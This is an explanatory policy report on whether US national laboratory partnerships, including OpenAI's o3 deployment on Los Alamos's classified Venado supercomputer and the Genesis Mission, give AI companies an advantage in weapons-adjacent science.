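# Do national laboratory partnerships give AI companies an advantage in weapons-adjacent science?

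## What the national laboratories have that an AI company might want

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, three of which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Since 2024 these laboratories have worked increasingly closely with companies that build general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, an OpenAI model runs on the Venado supercomputer, on a secret network where it can reach data from US nuclear tests. Does this give OpenAI a better model?

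Whether a partnership gives an AI company an advantage depends on which data it involves and whether the company's models learn from that data. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report from inside Los Alamos, describes the test record as "now training data for artificial intelligence". If that were true of OpenAI's own models, the company would have something its rivals could not buy. But a model can work with data for years and learn nothing from it, and much of what the laboratories hold is either already free to everyone or illegal to take away.

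### The laboratories

Most of the 17 national laboratories do civilian science. Argonne in Illinois, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Brookhaven in New York run large scientific machines that outside researchers can apply to use, and the Department of Energy says that many of its laboratories' instruments exist nowhere else. The three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. They also do other work. Chemists at Los Alamos, for example, use AI to design radiation treatments for cancer, though weapons take most of that laboratory's budget.

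The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then the NNSA laboratories have had to use computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether ageing warheads still work. They check both against old test results, which is why they care so much about old paper. In *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, Julie Maze, a group leader at the classified library, says "Today's stockpile depends upon it".

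### Data, scientists and machines

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, also directs the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build one AI platform for science out of government data, computers and laboratories. In *The Genesis Mission*, a 2026 interview in Power Magazine, Gil says the laboratories offer expertise, datasets and facilities that companies cannot replicate, in exchange for industry's best models, large-scale computing and speed. Gil is recruiting partners, so he has a reason to make the exchange sound attractive, but his account of what each side offers is fair.

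The classified library at Los Alamos holds tens of millions of items. The laboratory also draws on the records of Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado whose staff made thousands of plutonium cores for weapons and documented every process. Much of the department's material is not yet in a form that can be used to train a model. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* mentions handwritten notes, paper files and film, some of it unclassified. In *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026), Tiffany Clendenin, who manages a search tool for the Los Alamos archive, estimates that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index it. A company might therefore gain from a partnership even where no secrecy rule restricts the records, because someone has scanned them.

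The 17 laboratories also employ about 40,000 scientists, who are valuable to an AI company mostly because they can tell when an answer is wrong. Someone who has spent a career studying how metals behave under shock can write a question that no textbook answers, and can find the wrong step in a derivation that reads well. Some of this knowledge was never written down, and it is being lost; most of the people who created the Los Alamos archive have left.

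The laboratories' computers are impressive but less unusual than they were. El Capitan, at Livermore, performs a billion billion calculations a second, and the Los Alamos magazine ranked it the world's fastest supercomputer in spring 2026. But Gil (2025) pointed out in *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community* that governments used to be proud of machines that cost billions, and companies are now building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions.

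Experimental facilities are much harder to copy. One at Los Alamos uses two electron accelerators, set at right angles, to X-ray mock weapon parts as they implode inside a steel vessel. The parts contain another metal in place of plutonium. A recent test there took eight years from start to finish and was only the facility's 84th of its kind. In September 2025, another Los Alamos team used a proton beam to film a plutonium sample in motion, which nobody had done at that facility since 2007. Such measurements are rare, slow and expensive, and a company cannot find them by searching the web.

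### Who may see the data

Some laboratory data are open to anyone. The best-known example is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which Brookhaven began in 1971. After fifty years it held about 200,000 structures. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them, then used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins.

Other data are unclassified, but the government limits who may have them. Berkeley Lab, another of the 17, counts among these personal information, export-controlled information, and whatever a company has shared under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. A nuclear example is the layout of alarm systems at a plant that handles weapons material. According to a 2010 Department of Energy leaflet, people can see such information without a security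 clearance, but they must need it for official or authorised work and should generally work for the government or one of its contractors. Some foreign citizens whose organisation has a CRADA are also eligible. A signed agreement can therefore plausibly give a company access to such information that other companies lack.

Access to classified data requires both a clearance and a need to know. For nuclear weapons, the main category is Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of the weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The department's classification rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, presume that detailed weapon designs are classified. They presume the same of the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion,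 if that information is useful mainly to weapon designers. The department can also classify information that a private company produced on its own.

The record of US nuclear tests is partly public and partly secret. The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists 1,054 tests, 28 of them joint tests with the United Kingdom. It is free to download and gives the date, place and purpose of each test, and often a range for its explosive power, such as 20 to 150 kilotons. The detailed measurements that help a designer understand how a device behaved are mostly secret. So "nuclear test data" can mean a public table, from which a model would learn next to nothing about building a weapon, or some of the most closely guarded measurements the government has.

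### Using data without learning from it

An AI model is in effect a very large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that formula. Large models have billions of them. During training, a program shows the model examples, measures the error in its answers, and changes the weights to make the error smaller.

Suppose a company builds a model that predicts how far a spring stretches:

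stretch in millimetres = *w* × load in kilograms

The company trains the model on published measurements, arrives at *w* = 2, and gives a copy to a laboratory that works on a secret, softer spring. A scientist there enters a load of 7 kilograms, and the model returns 14 millimetres. Running a trained model like this is called inference. The real spring stretches 16.1 millimetres, so the scientist now knows that the model's answer is too low. But however many times the scientist runs the model, *w* stays at 2 in both the laboratory's copy and the company's.

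Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. If the laboratory fine-tunes its copy on the secret measurement, the program raises *w* to 2.3, and anyone who obtains that number can work out roughly how the secret spring behaves. The company's own copy still has *w* = 2. For the company to gain, somebody has to send back the new weight, the measurement, or at least a hint that the model underestimates soft springs. A scientist's general comment about where a model fails can help the company even if it contains no secret data.

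Chatbots make this harder to see, because answering from a document supplied with the question looks a lot like learning. Terrier, the search tool Clendenin manages, covers more than two million classified documents at Los Alamos. When a weapons researcher asks a question, it finds the relevant documents and uses them to answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The documents stay in the archive, and looking them up does not change the model's weights.

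A company can still learn from inference if it keeps users' conversations and trains on them later. Sandia National Laboratories prevented this for its staff's sensitive but unclassified questions by setting up its own copy of ChatGPT in a separate part of Microsoft's cloud, according to its *SandiaAI chat*. R&D World reports that the staff's questions do not go to Microsoft or OpenAI and do not train public models.

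Vox's phrase about training data therefore looks weaker. Its article describes scientists putting questions to an installed model, and it names no OpenAI model whose weights were adjusted using test results. Government computing was, however, used to train a company's model at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to the laboratory, Atomic Canyon needed a supercomputer to train its own model from scratch.

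### Weapons-adjacent science

Weapons-adjacent science is legitimate research that could also help someone make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Very little of it is weapon design. In the nuclear field it includes the physics of explosives, the behaviour of metals under extreme pressure, and parts of reactor and accelerator science. In biology it includes virology and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms or their parts. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, warned in Scientific American that faster research in synthetic biology could also yield roadmaps to biological weapons. In chemistry it includes toxicology and the methods for making drugs and pesticides.

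Secrecy rules are stricter for nuclear science than for biology or chemistry. Restricted Data is a nuclear category, and the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that basic chemistry, biology and medicine are open. The government can classify particular findings about biological or chemical weapons under other rules, but most of the underlying science is in journals that every AI company can read. Exclusive data are therefore most likely to matter in nuclear work, where the law also makes them hardest to take out of the laboratories. In biology and chemistry, a partner probably has more to gain from the laboratories' scientists or unpublished experiments than from classified records.

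### What would count as an advantage

A partner here is an AI company with a signed agreement with the department or one of its laboratories. To be testable, "advantage" has to mean an improvement in the partner's own models that is caused by the access and that a competitor could not get by other means at similar cost. A partner may also earn fees, win goodwill in Washington or find new customers, but none of these shows that its models are better at science.

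The phrase "own models" excludes a copy that is improved inside a laboratory and never leaves it. If Los Alamos fine-tuned a model on classified results and kept the weights on site, the laboratory would have a better tool, but the company's product would be unchanged.

The hardest part is showing that a partnership caused a model to improve. AI models have been getting better at science quickly, with or without laboratory partners, so a model's higher score after its company signs an agreement is weak evidence that the partnership helped. Better evidence would be a comparison of the same model with and without the laboratory's data, or a specific fault that laboratory scientists found and the company then fixed.

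AlphaFold shows why judging a company's advantage requires a comparison with its competitors. Gil cites AlphaFold as the kind of success the Genesis Mission should repeat 50 to 100 times. Data from the Protein Data Bank made it possible, but DeepMind's rivals could download the same structures, so DeepMind's lead did not come from privileged access to them.

Any advantage also depends on who the competitor is. If most leading American companies sign similar agreements, they may gain little on one another but still pull ahead of start-ups, foreign companies and the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Department of Energy says on its *Genesis Mission* website that it will open parts of the Genesis platform to qualified researchers and companies. The more widely it opens them, the smaller any such lead should be.

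## OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which helps most in mathematics and science. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the model would be o1 or another model in its series, and scientists from all three NNSA laboratories would share it.

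The weapons laboratories were already using OpenAI's models. Sandia opened its ChatGPT service to staff in May 2024, before any other site in the nuclear weapons complex had such a tool (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by January 2025, researchers across the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, such as designing materials and developing quantum algorithms. Sandia's service was for unclassified questions, but Los Alamos planned from the start to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, where scientists could use OpenAI's model on secret work.

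Los Alamos National Laboratory needed a company to supply the largest AI models. Jason Pruet, then the director of its National Security AI Office, told the laboratory's magazine that these models had become too capable to ignore in fields as different as mathematics, biological design and complex physical simulation. Weapons laboratories used to lead companies in computing, but Aric Hagberg, who heads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that with AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

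### The terms, as far as OpenAI described them

OpenAI set two conditions for nuclear work. It would review proposed uses selectively, and its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. OpenAI said the laboratories' nuclear programme aimed to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. This is part of the laboratories' work, but Los Alamos staff have since talked much more about maintaining the US arsenal.

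OpenAI said that it would work with Microsoft, its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. Neither explained what Microsoft would do. At Sandia, the chatbot runs in Microsoft's cloud, but Venado is the government's own machine and needs no Microsoft data centre. When Los Alamos announced seven months later that the model was running, it credited Nvidia and OpenAI and did not mention Microsoft.

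OpenAI made its announcement at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was due to demonstrate unreleased features there. Axios noted that the company had never shown US officials new technology before releasing it.

### The weights arrive

In May 2025 OpenAI representatives, accompanied by an armed escort, brought the weights of o3, the successor to o1, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Vox's Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reported the delivery. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not mention it in their announcements. Vox Media, which has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, discloses the agreement in Keating's article and maintains that its reporting is independent.

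The armed escort makes sense because anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without OpenAI. A company that sells access to its models over the internet normally keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers see only the answers. Here, OpenAI gave up at least physical control by letting a copy of the weights, one of its most valuable secrets, into a government building. The public record does not show the laboratory sharing any of its secrets with OpenAI.

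Venado opened in 2024 as a machine for general science. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) credits Venado's first year with advances in materials science, the treatment of disease and the resilience of the power grid. Most of that year had passed before OpenAI's o3 arrived, so these advances can't simply be credited to it. In one early project, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a team working with a German simulation centre used Venado to work toward a single model that could describe any material, even under extreme conditions. The team was training a scientific foundation model, which learns from scientific data and can then be used for many tasks in that science. The model was the researchers' own and did not use OpenAI's weights.

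It is unclear how long o3 was used for open science. Vox reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August. But on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that Venado was now running o3. The open period lasted about three months if Vox has the month right, and less if the move came well before August. That was the only period in which researchers could have used this copy of o3 on problems they were free to discuss with anyone at OpenAI.

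The move cut off a number of research projects that other scientists had been running on Venado, and those projects are one reason Los Alamos wanted more machines.

### Asking o3 a question

Suppose a metallurgist at Livermore wants help with a puzzling measurement. She types a question on her desktop computer, as she would with any chatbot. The question travels over a secure network to Venado in New Mexico, which runs o3's weights and sends back an answer. The process doesn't require the internet or OpenAI's computers.

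The model can draw on what it learned in training and what the metallurgist puts in her question. Because the network is classified, her question can include secret measurements. But inference doesn't change a model's weights, so neither Venado's copy of o3 nor the copies that OpenAI's customers use learn anything from those measurements.

A model on a closed network also becomes outdated. OpenAI can replace the model behind its public chatbot overnight, but on a closed network someone has to bring the newer model in.

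Vox writes that the chatbot "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. That is probably true in the sense that scientists can show it such data, but it does not mean that o3 can browse everything Los Alamos holds. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, showed Keating a tape library that he said contained the world's nuclear information. Keating reports that some of this material is too sensitive to keep on an accessible network, even inside the laboratory. Nobody has said publicly which collections o3 can search, or whether it can search any without a scientist supplying the documents.

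### Plutonium, simulations and demand

Los Alamos named two uses when it announced the system: studying how plutonium ages and making sure that safeguards against biological threats work. Plutonium is radioactive, and each atom that decays damages the surrounding metal and leaves a little helium behind. The plutonium cores of most US warheads are decades old. Without nuclear tests, scientists have to use old samples, theory and simulation to predict how the metal will behave, so a weapons laboratory might want such a model to help.

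A general AI model is trained on the open literature on plutonium. The laboratories hold the measurements that would show where this literature is incomplete, and many of them are secret. If any field could give an OpenAI model knowledge that its competitors lack, plutonium science is a good candidate. But the measurements, or something derived from them, would first have to leave the classified network and reach a model that OpenAI sells.

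OpenAI's o3 is distinct from the simulations that run on the same kind of machine. Grider told Vox that Venado lets his colleagues choose a "disease" for a virtual weapon and then watch it explode in a thousand variations. Weapons laboratories ran simulations for decades before chatbots existed. These programs use physicists' equations to calculate how materials move and heat up, and they don't need a language model. In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating said that staff are "basically using ChatGPT to interface with these systems". By that description, o3 is something like an assistant that helps set up the calculations and read the results. This could save a physicist a great deal of time without the model containing any weapons physics that OpenAI did not already have.

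Some of the benefits officials describe are still hopes. Mike Lang, who now directs the National Security AI Office, suggested to Keating that AI could help find explosives that are safer to handle, or weapon components that are cheaper and easier to make, but he did not claim that o3 had produced either. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, said in a statement (NNSA, 2025) that the agency was already using its computers to support AI work on diagnostic data, experiment design and facility operations. She was describing NNSA's use of AI in general, which includes many systems besides OpenAI's.

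Demand seems to be real. Grider said it was overwhelming from the start, and told Vox "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". In autumn 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory marked a year of the partnership by announcing that the laboratories had increased their use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. (The laboratory now uses "super intelligence" on its website to mean AI, not models that surpass people at everything.) These claims come from people who bought or run the system, and officials did not let Keating put questions to it himself. Still, busy scientists seldom keep using a tool that wastes their time. Heavy use doesn't show whether o3 is good at weapons physics in particular. Staff may mostly want it for writing code, which takes up much of a computational scientist's week, and Grider told Keating he hopes "we can get out of the code business".

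### Four things the announcements leave out

When OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA announced the deployment in 2025, none of them said whether anyone had fine-tuned the model on laboratory data, who would own the result, whether prompts or usage records went back to OpenAI, or what OpenAI was paid. Those facts would do most to settle whether the company gains a better model. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's headquarters also did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment on an article about AI and nuclear weapons.

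The closest thing to public evidence that o3 has been fine-tuned is Vox's sentence about nuclear test records serving as training data, but that sentence could refer to other models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Super Intelligence* explains that the laboratory is also developing its own models for particular sciences, and one of its projects combines scientific foundation models with AI agents that automate research. This is a guess, but the test records could be training models like these while o3's weights stay as OpenAI delivered them. If so, the new knowledge would be in models that belong to the laboratory, which says it wants to make its specialised models available to a broader community, though presumably not any trained on secret data.

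If somebody fine-tuned o3 on classified results, ownership of the resulting model would be complicated. Its weights would contain nearly everything in OpenAI's original weights, which the company guards closely, and could also reveal Restricted Data, which the company may not take away. So the laboratory could not simply give the weights to another AI company, and OpenAI could not use them in its public chatbot. Each side would probably need the other's permission to do anything with them outside the classified network. A contract could settle some of this in advance, but OpenAI and the laboratory did not say in their announcements what kind of contract they had signed.

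Because the network is closed, prompts are unlikely to reach OpenAI automatically, as they might from a chatbot on the web. Someone would have to export them, and exporting anything classified would require breaking the law or getting the material declassified first. Usage figures are less sensitive. A count of questions by subject, or a list of tasks that staff gave up on, might pass a security review and would be somewhat useful to a company deciding what to improve.

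OpenAI could also learn from the work through its own staff. The company promised to review proposed uses and to make cleared researchers available for consultation. If it has kept that promise, some of its staff know roughly what weapons scientists want from the model, and perhaps where it falls short. They cannot share secrets with colleagues who lack a clearance, but they may be able to say that a model needs to improve at some general kind of reasoning. In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), OpenAI says that it spent the year working with scientists across the national laboratories to learn where its models help and where they fall short. This shows that OpenAI values such information, but not that any came back from Venado, since most of those laboratories do civilian work.

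The price would also help show what OpenAI expects from the deployment. If Los Alamos pays an ordinary licence fee, the deployment looks like a sale to a demanding customer. If OpenAI supplies the model for little or nothing, it presumably expects another return, which could be scientific feedback but could just as easily be influence in Washington or later contracts. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the department in December 2025 does not show which is the case, because OpenAI says the two sides will leave specific projects to later agreements.

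### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos named only o3 in its August 2025 announcement. That December, OpenAI wrote of "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, and the laboratory also used the plural in autumn 2026, but neither identified a newer model. If the laboratory's staff are still using o3, which dates from spring 2025, weapons scientists may be working with a weaker model than the public can use. If OpenAI has delivered more models since, the partnership is more like a subscription, and OpenAI's staff have had more chances to hear what went wrong with the previous version.

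Los Alamos is also getting two new supercomputers, called Mission and Vision. One is for weapons research and the other is for less secret science, so that open projects no longer lose access when a machine switches to classified work. The schedule appears to have slipped, or at least reports of it have varied. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install an AI machine for basic science in 2026, and in April 2026 Vox expected both supercomputers to start that summer. By July, NNSA (2026) expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028, and promised only a single server with the new type of processor for testing in summer 2026.

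Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both machines around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which suit both conventional simulation and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Los Alamos has worked with Nvidia on processors for years. Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for such systems, says in NNSA's announcement that attention to needs like faster memory access has made the most difficult programs run much better. The laboratory's expertise has clearly improved Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI's competitors can buy them too.

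NNSA did not mention OpenAI when it announced the two machines. A year earlier, Los Alamos had written about expanding its work with both OpenAI and Nvidia, so OpenAI's models may well run on one or both machines. But the announcement does not reserve the machines for those models, and by 2028 the laboratory could choose among several suppliers.

### Other companies' models

Models from AI companies other than OpenAI may already be in use at the weapons laboratories. An online summary of an episode of the podcast *Big Ideas Lab* describes Anthropic as a maker of reasoning models that Livermore has deployed to speed up research. This is weak evidence because the summary gives no date and does not identify the models or the network they run on. It could be describing a chatbot on office computers rather than model weights on a classified supercomputer. The announcements about Venado cover only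 OpenAI, so they do not show whether Google's or xAI's models run at any of the three laboratories.

The technical barriers to a second supplier are falling. In June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud for information up to Secret/Restricted Data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). A cloud lets many users run software on shared machines, so laboratories may no longer need to dedicate a supercomputer, or arrange a delivery under armed guard, each time they want to try a commercial model on classified work. Whether NNSA will offer AI models there, and whose, matters a good deal to OpenAI, because its position on Venado would weaken if weapons scientists could use a competitor's model for the same questions.

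## The Genesis Mission and its industry partners

OpenAI's deployment on Venado gave scientists from three national laboratories access to its models. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, covers all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department has signed up dozens of companies for it, including most of OpenAI's main rivals. Being a partner is therefore no longer rare, but partners differ in what they contribute and what they receive in return.

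### What the order set up

Under Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the secretary of energy must build an American Science and Security Platform with six components:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for training and running models
- AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine work
- software for prediction, simulation and design
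- foundation models for particular sciences
- secure access to datasets, whether open, government-held or proprietary, plus synthetic data made on the department's computers
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run

The order describes the government's scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world. Their stated purpose is to train scientific foundation models and create agents that test hypotheses. The order does not mention improving commercial chatbots, but a company could still benefit if the laboratories start from its model or its engineers help with the training. The order leaves the rules on data use and intellectual property to the secretary.

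The order also set a timetable:

| Deadline | Date | Task for the secretary of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify computers, storage and networks the mission could use, including those of companies |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
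| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review what the laboratories can do with robotic experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of these deadlines the department met. It did produce the list of challenges, which had grown from 26 to 33 by the mission's first anniversary, according to a Department of Energy *FACT SHEET* (2026). The next three tasks are reviews and plans, which officials could finish without telling the public. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* quoted the department, while some of the deadlines were still ahead, as promising results "on an ongoing basis", which does not commit it to meeting them on time.

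The last deadline was soft, since the secretary only had to "seek to" demonstrate something. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that his teams would show a first working version during 2026. On 22 July the department announced that winners of its first funding competition would get access to the platform, including agents, partners' models and supercomputer time. A version of the platform was therefore probably running a month before the deadline, though the department only promised access in that announcement and reported no scientific result.

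### Who signed

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced that 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding. These memoranda state that the parties intend to work together, and they usually create no binding duties and transfer no money. Each signatory had either answered a public request for information or already had a project with the department, according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

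Four of the 24 signatories are best known for general AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia also make models, but they matter to the laboratories mainly as suppliers of chips, computers and cloud services. The other signatories include chip designers such as AMD and Cerebras, start-ups that use AI to discover materials, such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI, and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions.

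Meta is the most obvious company missing from the signatories. Its absence matters less because laboratories can download the weights of its Llama models without signing a memorandum. The Blaze noted that Elon Musk's xAI was not among the 55 companies on the department's earlier list of collaborators, but xAI had signed by 18 December.

The Department of Energy has since put a longer, undated list of 66 partner organisations on its website. The new names include Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models; Scale AI, which prepares training data; and Atomic Canyon, which trained a model at Oak Ridge. Many of the others process minerals, supply electricity or build aircraft parts. Meta is still not on the list, and neither is Anthropic.

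Anthropic's absence probably stems from a dispute over military use. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic's model, but the company refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. At the end of February 2026, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon, as Axios reported in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Agencies already using Claude had six months to phase it out. One of them was the Department of Energy, whose Idaho National Laboratory was testing Claude for coding, according to FedScoop. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

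In October 2026, however, Anthropic was among the companies that pledged resources to the mission. It is unclear when the department let Anthropic back in, or whether the company ever fully left. If it did lose access for half a year, that would be a rough natural experiment. Claude should then have fallen behind its rivals in the sciences where the laboratories help most, if partnership brings a large benefit.

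### What a memorandum commits anyone to

OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work. Groq (2025), a chip designer that signed on the same day, also calls its memorandum a framework and writes of "potential collaboration in areas of mutual interest". The department therefore probably worked from a template, but it was willing to change it. Joseph Krause, chief executive of Radical AI, said his company "went back and forth" with officials to fit the text to its robotic laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. A larger company could presumably have negotiated its own terms too, but none of the AI companies has mentioned any in its announcement.

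The department also promised that anything made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means that it should not depend on one supplier's technology. That would make it harder for a partner to use early access to make the laboratories dependent on it in the long term.

### The consortium

In February 2026 the Department of Energy added a membership body, the Genesis Mission Consortium. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium helps companies, universities and laboratories find one another, publicises funding calls and arranges agreements. TechWerx, an outside organisation, runs it. TechWerx belongs to RTI International, a research institute that manages it under a partnership intermediary agreement, a contract that lets an outsider act as a broker between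 the government and industry.

A company that wants to join starts at the consortium's website. It can also write to the department's partnerships office, sign up for the consortium's emails and respond to funding calls. The department's launch announcement mentions no membership fee or entry test, though the consortium may have both.

Members can join four working groups, on AI models, data, computing, and robotics. The data group is probably the most useful to an AI company. The laboratories cannot clean and label all their data at once, and a company in the group may learn early which collections they will prepare first, or persuade them to choose a format that suits its training software. That would give the company a modest head start, which it would share with the rest of the group.

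The Department of Energy (2026) reported that by July 2026 the consortium had 41 members from industry, non-profit organisations and philanthropy. All 17 national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites belonged, and the department was beginning to invite universities.

### Government money

The executive order committed no money. The first awards came on 10 December 2025 and totalled more than $320 million, part of it from the tax and spending law Congress passed that summer. In *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, Zhang (2025) reports that most of the $320 million went to national laboratories and that the Department of Energy had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the mission existed.

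Two of these awards created organisations that matter to AI companies. One gives four national laboratories a total of $40 million to build the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to other researchers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) lists industry among the cloud's intended users. A partner's competitors can therefore probably use any data the laboratories put there.

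The Transformational AI Models Consortium, despite its name, is separate from the membership body. Argonne received $30 million for it to build self-improving AI models using the department's data, facilities and expertise. That budget is tiny by industry standards, so Argonne will probably adapt an existing model rather than train a rival to GPT or Gemini from scratch. The existing model's developer could learn something from how it performs.

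The rest of the $320 million went to 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories and 37 awards for preparing data and building more reliable scientific models. Gil told Congress that data is "the heart of the equation" and that the department would have to prepare it one discipline at a time. The same tax and spending law set aside $150 million for work towards self-improving scientific models, mainly for cleaning and preparing data. It gave NNSA another $115 million for AI.

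In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for work on 21 of its challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Large teams had to include a private partner, and the department encouraged small teams to find one (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The rule gave universities and laboratories a reason to approach companies regardless of what they thought of the companies' models.

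The Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, they account for 157 of the 342 institutions taking part, more than any other kind. Most of these companies are not AI developers. The largest award, $60 million, is for a nuclear energy project that mainly aims to deliver and operate nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

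In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million together, and six small ones. It now counts 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). On the same day it announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship programme, as Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

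Two of the larger October projects are in biology and come fairly close to weapons-adjacent science. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training AI models, with the goal of producing resilient crops and useful microbes. The University of Washington will build AI tools for designing enzymes. If San Diego publishes its structures, they will help every AI developer, much as the Protein Data Bank did, but if companies on the team see them first, those companies will have a head start for as long as the data stay private. It is unclear from the project's description which will happen.

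### Weapons work inside the mission

Genesis began as a science programme with a national security component, and that component has grown. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) presented contributions from more than 15 agencies and a new set of challenges. Three of the challenges concern nuclear weapons directly. NNSA and the Pentagon want to use simulations and AI agents to design, test and certify weapon components faster. NNSA also wants to find and approve new materials for the nuclear arsenal, and to trace nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source. A fourth is to detect biological threats early and identify who is responsible.

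The Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to GovConWire. Its main project is a "Digital Biosecurity Forge" with Lawrence Livermore. Within a week of the mission's launch, NNSA asked companies what AI they could offer for national security, so it clearly wants commercial help. But the White House named no AI company in any of the four challenges, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents that will help design weapon components run on OpenAI's models, a competitor's, or an open-weight model that NNSA controls.

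### Pledges from the companies

The companies have also promised resources to the government. In July 2026 the department announced commitments of more than $800 million from consortium members, including computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, Wilkinson reports. The other eight, among them Anthropic and Google, therefore pledged about $700 million in total, though Wilkinson does not give their individual amounts.

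The amounts in these announcements overlap, so they can't be added together. July's $800 million and October's $2.4 billion would make $3.2 billion, but in November the department put its total at $2.5 billion, so most of the July money must also be in the October figure. Nvidia's $1 billion pledge is spread over five years, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), which reports on a post by Nvidia. The article dates the pledge to July, when the department's total for all partners was a little over $800 million. Either the department left the pledge out at first or the article has the wrong month.

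Credits also cost the giver less than their face value. If OpenAI values its credits at list price, providing $200 million of them costs only what it spends running the models, and some of the scientists who use them would never have paid. Still, the pledge shows that OpenAI is giving away some access within Genesis, whatever it charges at Los Alamos. In return, it can hope for a generation of scientists who are used to ChatGPT, even if its models get no better at physics.

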